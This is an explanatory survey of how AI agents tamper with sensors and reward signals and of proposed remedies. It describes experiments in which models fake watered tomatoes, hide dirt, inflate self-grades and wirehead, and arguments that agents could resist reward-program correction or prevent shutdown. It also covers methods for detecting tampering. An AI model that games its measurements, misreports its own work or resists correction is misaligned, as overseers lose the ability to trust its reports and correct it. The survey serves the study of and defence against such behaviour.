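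The definition allows a range because harmless actions also change what a sensor shows. For example, a robot that turns its head changes the relation between the room and its camera image, but nobody would call that tampering.

What counts as tampering also depends on the task, because S covers only the features relevant to it. A thermometer under a lamp still correctly shows the temperature of its own bulb, and a camera with a photograph taped in front of it still shows whatever is in front of it. Both count as tampering only because the designer wanted to measure something else. An agent could therefore study every physical detail of its thermometer and still not learn which uses of it are legitimate.

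Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would raise its reward. They look for such goals in causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from the agent's decision through the things it affects to the reward. If no chain of arrows from the decision to the reward passes through a variable, the agent cannot gain by changing that variable. If one does, the agent may or may not gain. For example, if the reward rises with a thermometer's reading, warming the thermometer with a lamp would raise the reward and holding ice to it would lower the reward, though both act through the same chain.

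If an agent's reward depends on a thermometer that it also uses to choose its actions, it has some reason to keep the thermometer accurate, because it may need the information later. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent loses this reason if its reward comes from a separate sensor that it doesn't otherwise use.

Sensor tampering is one form of reward tampering. In another, the agent leaves the thermometer alone and edits the program that turns readings into rewards, so that the program gives the maximum reward at any temperature. A fairly simple remedy is to have the agent rate possible futures with its current reward program. That program gives a cold room a low rating, so the agent gains nothing from the edit. But the agent may then resist its designers' corrections to the program, since a corrected program would lead it to act differently later. Everitt and colleagues avoid this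 with an agent that plans as if it would always follow its current program, and so has no reason to protect it. Neither version deals with the lamp, because the current program also gives a high rating to a reading of 23.

### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, took sensor tampering to its limit. They imagined a device, the delusion box, that sits between the world and the agent. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a function d, and it then receives

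o = d(oₑ)

instead of the world's real output, oₑ. At first d leaves everything unchanged. The lamp is a crude delusion box with d(x) = x + 4, whereas the full version can turn any observation into any other.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them, and considers which of four idealised agents would use it. An agent that maximises reward would use the box, because the reward is part of what it observes and the box can set it to 1, the highest possible value. An agent with a goal defined by observations would also use it, because the box can produce those observations sooner than the agent could bring them about. An agent that tries to predict its observations correctly would use the box to make them trivially predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge, meaning observations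 that rule out as many theories of the world as possible, would not use the box all the time, because the box's output teaches it nothing about the world outside.

For the agent that maximises reward, the reasoning comes down to a short calculation. Let P be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and let m be the average reward it expects per step if it doesn't use one. Trying to use the box brings at least P × 1. Leaving it alone brings at most P × m + (1 − P) × 1, if we generously assume a perfect reward wherever no box exists. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

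P > 1 / (2 − m).

If m is 0.5, the agent needs to be two-thirds sure that the box exists. If m is 0.9, it needs to be 91 percent sure, because it has less to gain. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can become as sure as necessary by exploring. They present most of their results as arguments, not formal proofs.

An agent that uses the box wrote the function d and knows exactly what d does. It need not believe anything false about the world, so better attribution would not stop it from using the box. Papers often call this "self-delusion", but it differs from the case of an imitator that takes its own guess as evidence.

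### Rewards that depend on the whole history

A reward program cannot determine what produced a sensor reading from that reading alone, but the full history of actions and observations gives it much more information. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed rule of behaviour reliably does the task, a reward based on this history can always prevent sensor tampering. The program rewards the agent only as long as the history matches that rule. In the room, the agent would receive a reward only if it had run the heater at every step and never touched the lamp.

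This proves that a suitable reward exists, but not that it is useful. A designer who can write down the right behaviour could program the agent to do it without rewards. A useful reward has to depend on whether the room is warm, however the agent warmed it. For example, the program might subtract 4 degrees from every reading taken while the lamp was on. This correction relies on the record of the agent's actions, which also solves the problem of the lamp left on since yesterday. But it covers only the tricks the designer has thought of, so the program would not correct the reading if the agent used a candle instead.

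Basing the reward on the history doesn't protect the reward program either, because once the agent has replaced the program, the original can no longer withhold reward.

### Rewards that depend on beliefs

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, moved the reward from the observations to the agent's picture of the world. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its past actions and observations. It then works out what state the world is probably in, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a value, rates that state. The value of a history h is

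u(h) = Σ P(z | h) × u(h, z),

where z is a possible course of events in the world and the sum covers all of them.

Suppose the agent values the room's temperature. The heater will bring the room to 21 degrees. The agent isn't sure about the lamp, and gives a probability p to the theory that it warms the whole room to 23 degrees. Otherwise the room will be at 19. The lamp's expected value is

23p + 19(1 − p) = 19 + 4p.

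If p is 0.1, this is 19.4, and the agent uses the heater. It would choose the lamp only if p were above 0.5. The thermometer will show 23 in either case, but the agent now treats the reading only as evidence about the room, and it will discount that evidence if it knows it is holding a lamp to the thermometer.

Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be well, not merely to look well. A film on television changes what he observes without changing what he believes about the dogs.

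The designer has to define the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so Hibbard proposes giving the agent descriptions, such as text or pictures, to match with structures in the model once it exists. He acknowledges that the match can fail, and that he gives examples of the approach rather than a proof that it works for a broad class of agents.

Everitt and colleagues add that the reward program must be able to interpret the agent's beliefs. The agent's model might store 90 percent confidence that a room is warm as (0.9, 0.1), then store the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9) after further training. A reward program that still used the old format would favour a cold room. An agent that foresaw this might try to prevent further training, unless its designers built it to plan as if its model would never change.

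The agent's beliefs may also lack the right facts, because training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the room's temperature only if some future observation could reveal it. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent that can stick fake diamonds to its own camera lens and later clear the lens, so predicting its observations well requires remembering where the real diamonds are. Similarly, an agent that might one day remove the lamp has to remember that the reading will fall from 24 to 20. But even if the agent stores 20 and 4 separately, neither it nor its designer can tell from that alone whether the room is at 20 degrees or at 24.

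In his 2013 note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard responded to the worry about inaccurate models by arguing that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways first, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That is a good answer for errors that surprise the agent, but not for the error about the lamp, because the agent predicts every reading correctly and could go on heating its thermometer indefinitely.

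In a related approach by Everitt and Hutter (2016), the agent uses its reward signal to learn a utility function. A constraint based on the agent's beliefs limits its actions and removes the incentive to tamper with the signal, so no one has to list the actions that count as tampering.

### Rewards that follow only permitted paths

The reward in the last column of the table is a simple case of a path-specific objective, a term used in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022). The designer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy for an agent to misuse. The agent then rates each action by assuming that the delicate part turns out as it would under some default action, while everything else changes as the rated action would change it.

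In the room, the delicate part is b, the extra warmth of the thermometer, and the default is to do nothing. The agent has to leave out the lamp's effect on b, so it rates the heater at 21 + 0 and the lamp at 19 + 0. It knows that the thermometer would read 23 with the lamp on, but the extra 4 degrees don't count toward the lamp's rating.

In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Marking the person's position as delicate removes the agent's reason to change it. The agent then rates the short way as if the person were still there, so it takes the long way. It can still use a change it didn't cause, so if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

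The same holds if the agent itself pushed the person in by accident. Farquhar and colleagues had the agent act at random a tenth of the time, and after an accidental push it took the short route, because the person's place in the river was by then part of the present situation. The agent likewise treats a lamp it left on yesterday as part of the present situation.

The approach needs a correct diagram of what affects what, and someone has to decide which parts are delicate. The agent needs an estimate of how those parts would have developed by default. The designer can produce this estimate by simulating a trusted way of behaving, applying a rule about how the delicate parts usually change, or assuming that they stay as they are.

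Over more than one step, an agent generally can't get the numbers it needs to rate an action from experiments alone. Suppose a warm room slowly distorts the thermometer's casing. To rate the heater, the agent has to work out the next temperature as if the room were heated, but the distortion as if it were not. A real room can't be heated and unheated at the same time. A simulator can run the two cases separately and combine them, but outside a simulator the agent has to rely on further assumptions.

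A correct calculation removes the agent's motive to alter the reading, but the agent can still alter it by accident. If the agent switches on the lamp to read the dial in the dark, the lamp also warms the thermometer, and the objective neither rewards nor penalises this. Anyone else who relies on the thermometer still gets a false reading. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be "stable", so that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They describe proving stability as an open problem.

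Their simulation shows what happens without it. A program recommended articles to users whose interests drifted towards whatever it showed them. Treating those interests as delicate slowed but did not stop the drift, without much loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

### A reward and what it stands for

All three remedies assume that the designer can say which variable matters. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the designer cannot avoid this by the easier method of rewarding the agent when the room is warm and letting it work out what the rewards are for. Their reason is that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the goal is to receive the reward signal itself, rather than to achieve the warmth it indicates.

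Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. In what he calls the distal model, the reward is the number on the box, while in the proximal model it is the number the camera reads. Both models fit everything that has happened so far. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. No experiment can refute the proximal model, because the agent never receives a reward that differs from the one the camera sends.

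In the room example, the reward could be either the room's temperature or the thermometer's reading. Suppose the agent gives the reading theory a 1 percent chance of being right, and the room returns to 18 degrees before each step. The heater earns 21 under either theory. The lamp earns 19 if the reward is the temperature and 23 if it is the reading. Trying the lamp once risks losing 2 degrees of reward, but could lead to a gain of 2 degrees at that step and every later one. With 100 steps to go, the expected gain is 0.01 × 200 = 2 and the expected loss is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the test is just worth making. If the lamp earns 23, the agent will use it at every remaining step.

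The conclusion depends on five assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at thinking of theories about where its reward comes from. It must plan rationally and see the value of testing those theories. It must not start out considering the proximal model far less plausible than the distal one. Testing must have little downside, and the agent must be able to gain lasting control of its reward. Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for a program that plays chess. "I get a reward for winning" is so much simpler than a theory involving the planet Earth and a computer on it that the program would never test the second theory. He has also designed an agent that violates the assumption about planning.

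Where the assumptions hold, Cohen expects much worse outcomes than the one in the lamp example. People would switch off an agent they caught covering its camera, so an agent that plans far ahead would do best to make sure nobody could switch it off.

The argument applies to an agent that has to learn its goal from the rewards it receives and then pursues whatever goal it has learned. Some researchers doubt that training by reward produces agents that pursue reward in this way, and the interview also discusses this disagreement. The argument does not apply to Hibbard's agent, because its designer gives it a goal about the room. But the designer then has to identify which part of the agent's model represents the room.

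### False primes

To detect tampering by examining the model, someone has to be able to tell a warmed room from a warmed thermometer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for AI safety methods that would work even in the worst case, hopes that this is always possible. A good reading that comes from a warm room has a different cause from one that comes from tampering, so the model's internal calculations might differ too. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses an example from number theory to consider how this hope could fail.

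The Fermat test is a quick way to check whether a number n is prime. You pick a random number a smaller than n, raise it to the power n and divide the result by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. For n = 5 and a = 2, the power is 32 and the remainder is 2, so 5 passes. For n = 6 and a = 2, the power is 64 and the remainder is 4, so 6 fails. Every prime passes for every a, and nearly all other numbers fail for some a.

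Some numbers that are not prime also pass for every a. The smallest of these Carmichael numbers is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a factor, happen to divide 560. A prime passes because it has no smaller factors, while 561 passes by coincidence, but the test gives the same result for both.

In the analogy, a prime is a warm room, a passing result is a high reading, and a Carmichael number is a lamp. False primes are so rare that testing random numbers would hardly ever turn one up. But if we search for a number that passes the test and also has a property that is rare among primes and common among other numbers, we may well find a false prime. An agent that searches for actions with a high predicted reading runs the same risk, and it will find tampering if tampering is easier than the real task.

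Mathematicians have better tests. The Rabin-Miller test looks at square roots of 1, which are numbers below n whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. If n is an odd prime, the only ones are 1 and n − 1. For 561 there are others, such as 67, because 67 × 67 = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. But mathematicians found tests like this in the 1970s, long after the Fermat test. Training could likewise produce a model that has learned the equivalent of the Fermat test but nothing that could separate the two cases.

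ARC knows of no two clearly different mechanisms that are impossible to tell apart efficiently. Even the primes don't provide an example, because better tests exist. Still, the author gave only about a 20 percent chance that a general theorem saying such mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The theorem would have to cover every possible calculation, and nobody has yet defined precisely what makes two mechanisms distinct.

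If the theorem is false, some popular remedies fail because the model has no efficient way to determine whether it is tampering. Rewarding it for honest answers about tampering cannot teach it to do so, and studying its inner workings would not help people determine this either.

This problem differs from the one Cohen and colleagues describe. Their agent can distinguish paper in front of a camera from a number on a box, but its rewards give it no reason to treat the two differently.

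### Harder sensors and disturbed training data

The most practical defence is to add sensors of different kinds. With a second thermometer on the far wall, both thermometers read 21 after the agent uses the heater, but they read 23 and 19 after it uses the lamp. Rewarding the average wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because (23 + 19) / 2 is also 21. Rewarding the lower reading would, since it is 21 for the heater and 19 for the lamp. An agent with two lamps could still get 23 by warming both thermometers, so each new sensor makes tampering harder but doesn't rule it out. Hiding a sensor helps only as long as the agent can't work out that it is there.

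ARC considers how far designers could go to detect tampering. They could install many redundant sensors, use other AI systems to look for weak points, and reject any record that might conceivably come from tampering. They would only need to notice that something looked odd, not prove what had happened. ARC has two worries about relying on this approach. All the readings end up as data on some computer, so a system that controlled the computer could rewrite them together. Safety would also depend on the defenders staying stronger than systems that would tamper if they could.

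A less demanding aim is to build sensors that nobody could fool by accident. A lamp can warm an ordinary thermometer without anyone meaning it to, but a thermometer could be sealed so that it gives a false reading only after a long and exact series of steps. An agent that carried out those steps would presumably be aiming at the false reading, and that aim might be detectable even if the prediction looked normal. However, an agent might find the series just by searching for plans that score well, without representing it as tampering.

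Designers can also include examples of disturbed sensors in the training data. They could cover the camera several times and mark the resulting rewards as false. Cohen replies in Hear This Idea that the mark must reach the agent somehow, for example when someone presses a button. The proximal model then becomes "the reward is what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which fits the new data as well as the distal model does. But this revised model is more complicated, and Cohen concedes that enough such examples might make the agent dismiss it. He would like to see people test this.

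Arbital's *Environmental goals*, a page on a site that explains ideas in AI safety, suggests training an agent in stages not to tamper with its reward. The agent's task is to put an apricot on a plate, and a person presses a reward button when they see one there. Trainers gradually give the agent more powers, each of which gives it an easier way to get the reward without producing an apricot. At first, a second signal marks every reward obtained this way as fake. Later, the trainers switch that signal off, continue to expand the agent's powers and check whether it still produces real apricots. To pass, the agent must also get better at producing them, because an agent that had stopped learning would avoid tampering too.

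The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky comments there that the approach is worth trying but may teach the wrong lesson. The agent might learn not to interfere with its own reward without learning to care about apricots, and the difference would show if someone else began to tamper with the button. In the room example, if a visitor left a lamp beside the thermometer, it could read 23 while the room was still cold. An agent that had learned only "don't heat the thermometer yourself" would correctly attribute the change to the visitor and accept the reading, whereas one that had learned to care about the room would move the lamp.

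### When the agent is part of the room

The formulas so far give the agent a fixed list of actions, a channel for observations and a mind that nothing else can change. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* makes this division explicit by modeling the environment's state, the observations, the agent's internal states and its actions separately. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts Alexei, an agent who acts on his world through defined channels, with Emmy, who is part of hers. Real machines are like Emmy, so several of the tools above don't work as intended for them.

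An agent can affect its own baseline, which is what it expects to happen when it does nothing. Suppose the computer that runs the agent warms the room by half a degree per step while the agent plans. Doing nothing then differs from being absent, because the agent still plans when it takes no action. The baseline therefore includes the half degree, and the agent attributes it to the sun. If the agent plans harder, it warms the room more, although planning isn't on its list of actions.

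An agent that can write to the disk where its history is stored can also alter that record, for example by deleting the entry for the lamp. This undermines a reward that depends on the whole history, because such a reward requires an accurate history. A reward that depends on the agent's beliefs has the same weakness if the agent can edit where those beliefs are stored. Everitt and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that actions and observations have well-defined channels, and that the reward program and the predictive model affect the world only through the agent's actions.

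Ring and Orseau removed part of the boundary between the agent and the world by letting the world read and rewrite the agent's program. They studied a special case in which the only danger was that the world would replace the agent with a useless one. With the delusion box set to the maximum, the reward could fall only if this happened. The best strategy for an agent that maximised reward was then the same as for an agent that aimed only to keep its own program unchanged.

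## Experiments in which agents can alter what is measured

The arguments about the lamp and the delusion box concern what an ideal agent would gain by tampering. Researchers have also tested real agents in small artificial worlds where a reading can improve even if the thing it measures does not.

An agent that tampers with a sensor may be unable to tell a changed sensor from a changed world, like the agent whose model has the lamp warming the whole room. Or it may be able to tell the difference and tamper because training rewarded it for doing so. Better sensors could help a confused agent, but an agent that gets more reward by tampering needs a different reward function. Both kinds of agent can behave the same way, so whether an experiment can distinguish them depends on its design.

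### Tomatoes that only look watered

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) introduced a tomato-watering game in which an agent walks around a small grid and waters plants that keep drying out. When the agent stands on a tile that holds a bucket, every tomato looks watered, but the plants keep drying. The observed reward is based on how many tomatoes look watered, while a hidden score tracks how many are actually watered.

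*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned this game and eight others into text for language models. At each step, a model received the grid as characters, along with its last four observations and actions, and chose a direction. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
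| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Rough maximum | 55 | 15 |

About three quarters of GPT-5-mini's observed reward came from tomatoes that only looked watered. None of Qwen3-235B-Instruct's observed reward came from such tomatoes, and it watered the most plants, though it reached only a third of the estimated maximum. All four models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how models from late 2026 would perform.

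Çağatan and Zhao left the goal and the rewards out of the prompt to see what the models would do in an unfamiliar world. The models therefore had no observed reward to pursue, and nobody had told them to water anything. A model might stand on the bucket tile because it looks like a destination. In another game, Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook a tile that could shut it down for an item to collect, walked into it, and then reasoned that the item "must have been picked up". The tomato scores show that models end up where the display is false, but a misunderstanding explains this at least as well as an incentive does.

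Stating the goal would remove some of the doubt. In a boat-racing game, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, out of about 45. Çağatan and Zhao did not repeat this test with the tomatoes. Even with the goal stated, a model aiming for wet tomatoes might treat the display as accurate. A more direct test would stop the model on the bucket tile and ask how many tomatoes will look dry once it steps off. If it predicts that some will, it can distinguish the display from the actual state of the plants.

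It would be safer to look for that expectation in the model's internal activity as well as in its answer, because the models in Cetoli's word-replacement test registered changes that they almost never reported. The larger models in that test were not clearly better at noticing the changes.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by rewarding them in four of the other games. In the boat race, the agent is supposed to go round a track, but it earns its reward by crossing arrow tiles. Before training, the models had poor observed rewards and poor hidden scores. Afterwards, the two largest stepped back and forth over one arrow, with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. The board has no false display, so a false sensor reading cannot explain this behavior. Completing laps would have added little to their reward, since Qwen3-235B-Thinking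 earned only about 24 that way. The smaller models kept repeating the first behavior that earned reward and never tried a full lap.

### Dirt under a rug

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives clearer evidence of an incentive, using a cleaning robot in a simulated room. The room has one bin and 25 cells, four of them dirty. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, while the true score is the number of loads that reach the bin.

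Osei trained a small neural network for 500 episodes on changes in the sensor's count, with some extra guidance towards dirt and the bin. The trained robot ended with a count of 23 out of a possible 24 and a true score of 0. It had covered two patches of dirt and delivered nothing.

The robot could tell covered dirt from clean floor because the network's input marked them differently. But it received the same reward for both, and covering dirt takes one action while delivering it takes a trip across the room. The design therefore supports the incentive explanation, but it does not show that the network kept track of the difference internally, since nothing in its training made the difference useful.

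For this room, Osei proves that

gain in sensor count = loads delivered + patches covered + loads never delivered.

The last term is at most 1 because the robot carries one load at a time, so penalising the second and third terms is the same as penalising the gap between the sensor and the truth, even though the robot never receives the true score. With this penalty, the final robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four loads. But Osei also trained it for longer and gave it recordings of honest cleaning, so the comparison does not show how much the penalty achieved alone. The figures for the first robot are also slightly inconsistent. The floor went from 20 clean cells to 23, a gain of 3, but Osei counts a gain of 2 when checking the formula.

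The penalty works because someone listed every way the robot could make this sensor give a false reading. If the robot could also hide dirt by pushing it under a cupboard, the penalty would need another term.

### Models that grade their own work

A language model that grades its own answers and receives the grade as its reward can set the reading directly. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, first released in November 2025, work out when this pays better than doing the task. ("Wireheading" is a common name for an agent's manipulation of its own reward signal.) Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and three conditions hold:

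- Some action always produces the maximum reading of 1.
- Honest work earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1.
- The manipulating action is available in every situation.

An agent that always manipulates the reading receives a reward of 1 at every step. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, its total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). An agent that works honestly for one step, receiving r, and manipulates the reading from then on gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). This is lower by at least 1 − r, so always manipulating gives the higher total whenever r is below 1. If honest work earns at most 0.9 per step, each honest step gives the agent at least 0.1 less reward than manipulating would.

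The proof describes the best possible behaviour and leaves open whether training will find it. Africa and Ting therefore trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic and summarising a news story in one sentence. They compared three ways of setting the reward:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
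|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score |
| Self-grade | Yes | The model's own grade |

On summaries, Llama's self-assigned reward rose to about 0.95 while its outside score stayed near 0.05, below the control condition's outside score of about 0.20. When self-assigned grades determined the reward, they exceeded outside scores by about 0.92 on summaries but only 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75 percent of the answers right, so a model can learn to inflate its grades without abandoning the task.

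This experiment tests incentives better than the tomato game does, because the honest and self-grade conditions use identical prompts and differ only in the reward. In the honest condition, where the models' grades earned them nothing, they still overrated their summaries by about 0.55. The incentive therefore accounts for roughly 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37 of the inflation in the self-grade condition. The rest may arise because the models misjudge quality, or because the two scores use different scales. The outside score measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, models in the honest condition hardly overrated themselves.

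The reward in the self-grade condition did not depend on the answer, so training did not favor correct answers and accuracy was low.

### A button that satisfies every need

In two studies from November 2026, tampering destroyed an agent's performance even though other behavior would have earned more reward. The agents played DoorKey, a game that requires them to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Since an untrained agent rarely reaches the goal by chance, designers often add smaller rewards along the way. In these studies, the extra reward came from artificial "needs" that the agent relieved through actions such as picking up an object.

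In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used a program to search for the needs that best helped agents learn, then added a button that set every need to zero without penalty. All 20 training runs learned to solve the game without the button, but only 4 of 20 did with it. Average success over all of training fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below the 0.29 of agents that received only the reward for the goal. The search had never included a button, so it could not have selected needs for how well they worked when one was present.

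The predecessor study, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), used three hand-chosen needs and found the same collapse. Agents solved the game in 71 of 80 runs without the button and 2 of 80 with it. In a second game, success fell from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20.

These agents were not confused about their needs. They observed the needs directly, alongside the picture of the room, and the button really did reset them. But the reward did not favour giving up on the goal either. Let D be the sum of the squares of the needs. The agent's extra reward at each step is the fall in D, so over T steps the total is

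(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

Each of the three needs starts at 0.5, so D₀ = 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Since D can't fall below zero, pressing the button can earn at most 0.75 in total. Reaching the goal in 17 steps, the length of a typical shortest route, earns about 0.98 by itself. The best plan is to press the button once or twice and also reach the goal. Metoyer counted later rewards slightly less and found a plan worth at least 1.46 in each of 200 sampled rooms. The trained agents got about 0.7.

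The experiment therefore supports a third explanation, that the agents failed to learn. Their behaviour had stayed close to random, and they did not press the button excessively. In the later study, they pressed it on 7.9 percent of steps towards the end of training, while an agent choosing among the seven actions at random would press it on 14.3 percent.

Metoyer suggests that an agent acting at random already hits the button often enough to collect most of the 0.75. The frequent small rewards from the button may mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. Nobody has tested this, and both studies used one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings. A small penalty of 0.1 per press removed the problem, with all 20 runs succeeding, compared with 3 of 20 at 0.01. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 would succeed at the larger penalty.

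Each of the four designs leaves a doubt that one more measurement could reduce:

| Experiment | Explanation it supports best | Measurement that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Misunderstanding | Ask what the tomatoes will look like from the next tile, and look for the same expectation in the model's activity |
| Rug | Incentive | Check whether the network's inner layers still separate covered dirt from clean floor |
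| Self-grading | Incentive, on top of poor judgement | Check whether the model's activity still separates good summaries from bad ones when it gives both full marks |
| Reset button | Failure to learn | Pay similar small rewards at random moments, with no button, and see whether learning still fails |

### Finding tampering in a model's internal activity

Several of these measurements require a way to read what a model represents about the true state of the world. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first set of tests for such methods. Each example includes several measurements of one outcome, any of which may be false. A language model learns to predict the measurements, and a detector must then use that model to decide whether the outcome occurred.

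In the simplest of their four datasets, a short computer program puts a diamond in a vault. Later lines, written as the actions of a protector and a robber, may remove it. Three checks test how shiny and how hard the contents are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears in their description. The robber might take the diamond but leave an equally hard rock, and other lines might change the functions that report the shine and the description. All three checks then pass, although the vault holds no diamond.

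The detector's designers know the truth only for "trusted" examples, which are simple enough to rule out tampering. Nobody tells the detector which successes are fake in the remaining, "untrusted" examples. In the room with the thermometer, trusted examples would be days when someone had locked the lamp away.

One method uses failed tampering to learn to detect successful tampering. If the agent heats only one of two thermometers, the disagreement between their readings suggests interference. Roger and colleagues train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activity, to separate cases where the measurements disagree from cases where they agree. They leave out the untrusted cases where every measurement is positive. They hope the probe learns signs of tampering that it can also detect when the agent has heated both thermometers and the readings match.

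Roger and colleagues scored each detector by how often it rated a genuine success above a fake one, so guessing would score 0.5. Results varied between the datasets:

- **Diamonds:** Four methods beat the simple baselines. The paper contradicts itself on whether they came close to a detector trained on the true answers.
- **Stories about an AI with a profit target:** In some stories the AI fakes its bank records. The probe for disagreement did best but remained far from perfect.
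- **Text edits:** The model had to judge whether a particular condition had triggered changes to a text. The same probe clearly beat the baselines but again fell well short.
- **Computer programs that pass their tests:** Some of the programs were wrong anyway. The new methods did no better than the baselines.

The probe for disagreement needs strong traces of failed tampering, and the last two datasets contain none. The language models were also poor at predicting the test results for computer programs, so they may have had little knowledge for a detector to find. A working detector shows that the model's activity distinguishes real from fake success, but a detector could fail either because the model lacks the distinction or because the method missed it.

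Roger and colleagues themselves wrote the tampering into the data. An agent that learned to tamper through reward might represent tampering differently, or learn to hide it if trained against a detector.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) addresses a related problem. It measures how well a set of trusted examples accounts for a model's behaviour on a new input, instead of searching the model's internal activity for a pattern. It was tested mainly on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. In language models it scored at least 0.98 on the same kind of scale, even when backdoors were deliberately disguised and methods that read internal activity failed. This is encouraging for tampering detection, but the heated thermometer is a different case, because somebody plants a backdoor in a model, whereas an agent may discover the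 lamp through the same general reasoning that it uses for the heater.

*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses a causal diagram to distinguish false readings from real changes. For example, a lamp beside a thermometer changes only the reading, while a warm room also melts the ice in a glass on the table. The method treats the two as different interventions on the diagram and estimates which one occurred. The diagram must be known in advance or learned from data. The two cases would be harder to tell apart if an agent could also melt the ice separately.

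Whether the agent's effect can be separated from the true value also depends on how many independent ways the agent can alter the measurements. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) considers landowners who are paid for carbon in their soil and can distort the measurements by drying it. Drying affects every sensor through one physical change, though some sensors respond more than others. Similarly, suppose a lamp in a room at r degrees adds s degrees to a near thermometer and half as much to a far one, and they read 23 and 21. Then r + s = 23 and r + s/2 = 21, so s is 4 and the room is at 19 degrees. But if the agent can adjust each reading separately, there are three unknowns and only two readings. The paper states that a single round of reports cannot settle such a case without further information.

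Tampering can also outlast the agent that did it. Some AI agents now rewrite the software around them, including the code that runs their tests, and pass the changes on to their next version. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that false improvements can then accumulate from one version to the next. A later version would start with them already in place, as the thermometer agent starts with yesterday's lamp. The audit therefore examines the changes to the code, whereas earlier tests checked only whether an agent cheated on one task.

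### Separating feedback from the action

Designers can also try to remove the agent's incentive to alter what is measured, so that detecting such changes matters less. In 2020 Kumar, Uesato and colleagues built REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world in which the agent's feedback passes through physical blocks. The agent can change its feedback by pushing the blocks. Ordinary games hide this problem because they keep the score where the player cannot reach it.

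*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, a companion paper by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, proposed a remedy and tested it in this world. The agent carries out one action but asks a supervisor to rate another, drawn independently from the same probabilities. Suppose the supervisor would rate the heater 1 and the lamp 0, and using the lamp adds 2 to whatever rating the agent receives. If the agent asks about the action it takes, the heater scores 1 and the lamp scores 2, so training favours the lamp.

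Now suppose the agent tosses one coin to choose its action and another to choose its question. It uses the lamp half the time, which adds an average of 1 to the answer to either question. The heater scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the lamp 0 + 1 = 1, so training favours the heater. The tampering still happens at first, but it raises both scores equally and no longer gives the lamp an advantage. Randomly choosing when to run the heater removed the influence of the open window in the same way.

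The remedy fails if tampering can depend on the question. Suppose the lamp raised only the ratings of lamps, and by 4 instead of 2. The lamp would then score 0 + 2 = 2 on average and the heater 1, so training would favour the lamp again. The remedy also requires a supervisor who can judge actions that the agent has not taken. Africa and Ting's honest condition separates feedback more simply, by ignoring the model's grade. This removed the inflation due to reward in their experiment, but only because a trustworthy outside score was available to replace the grade.

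### Whether trained agents seek reward

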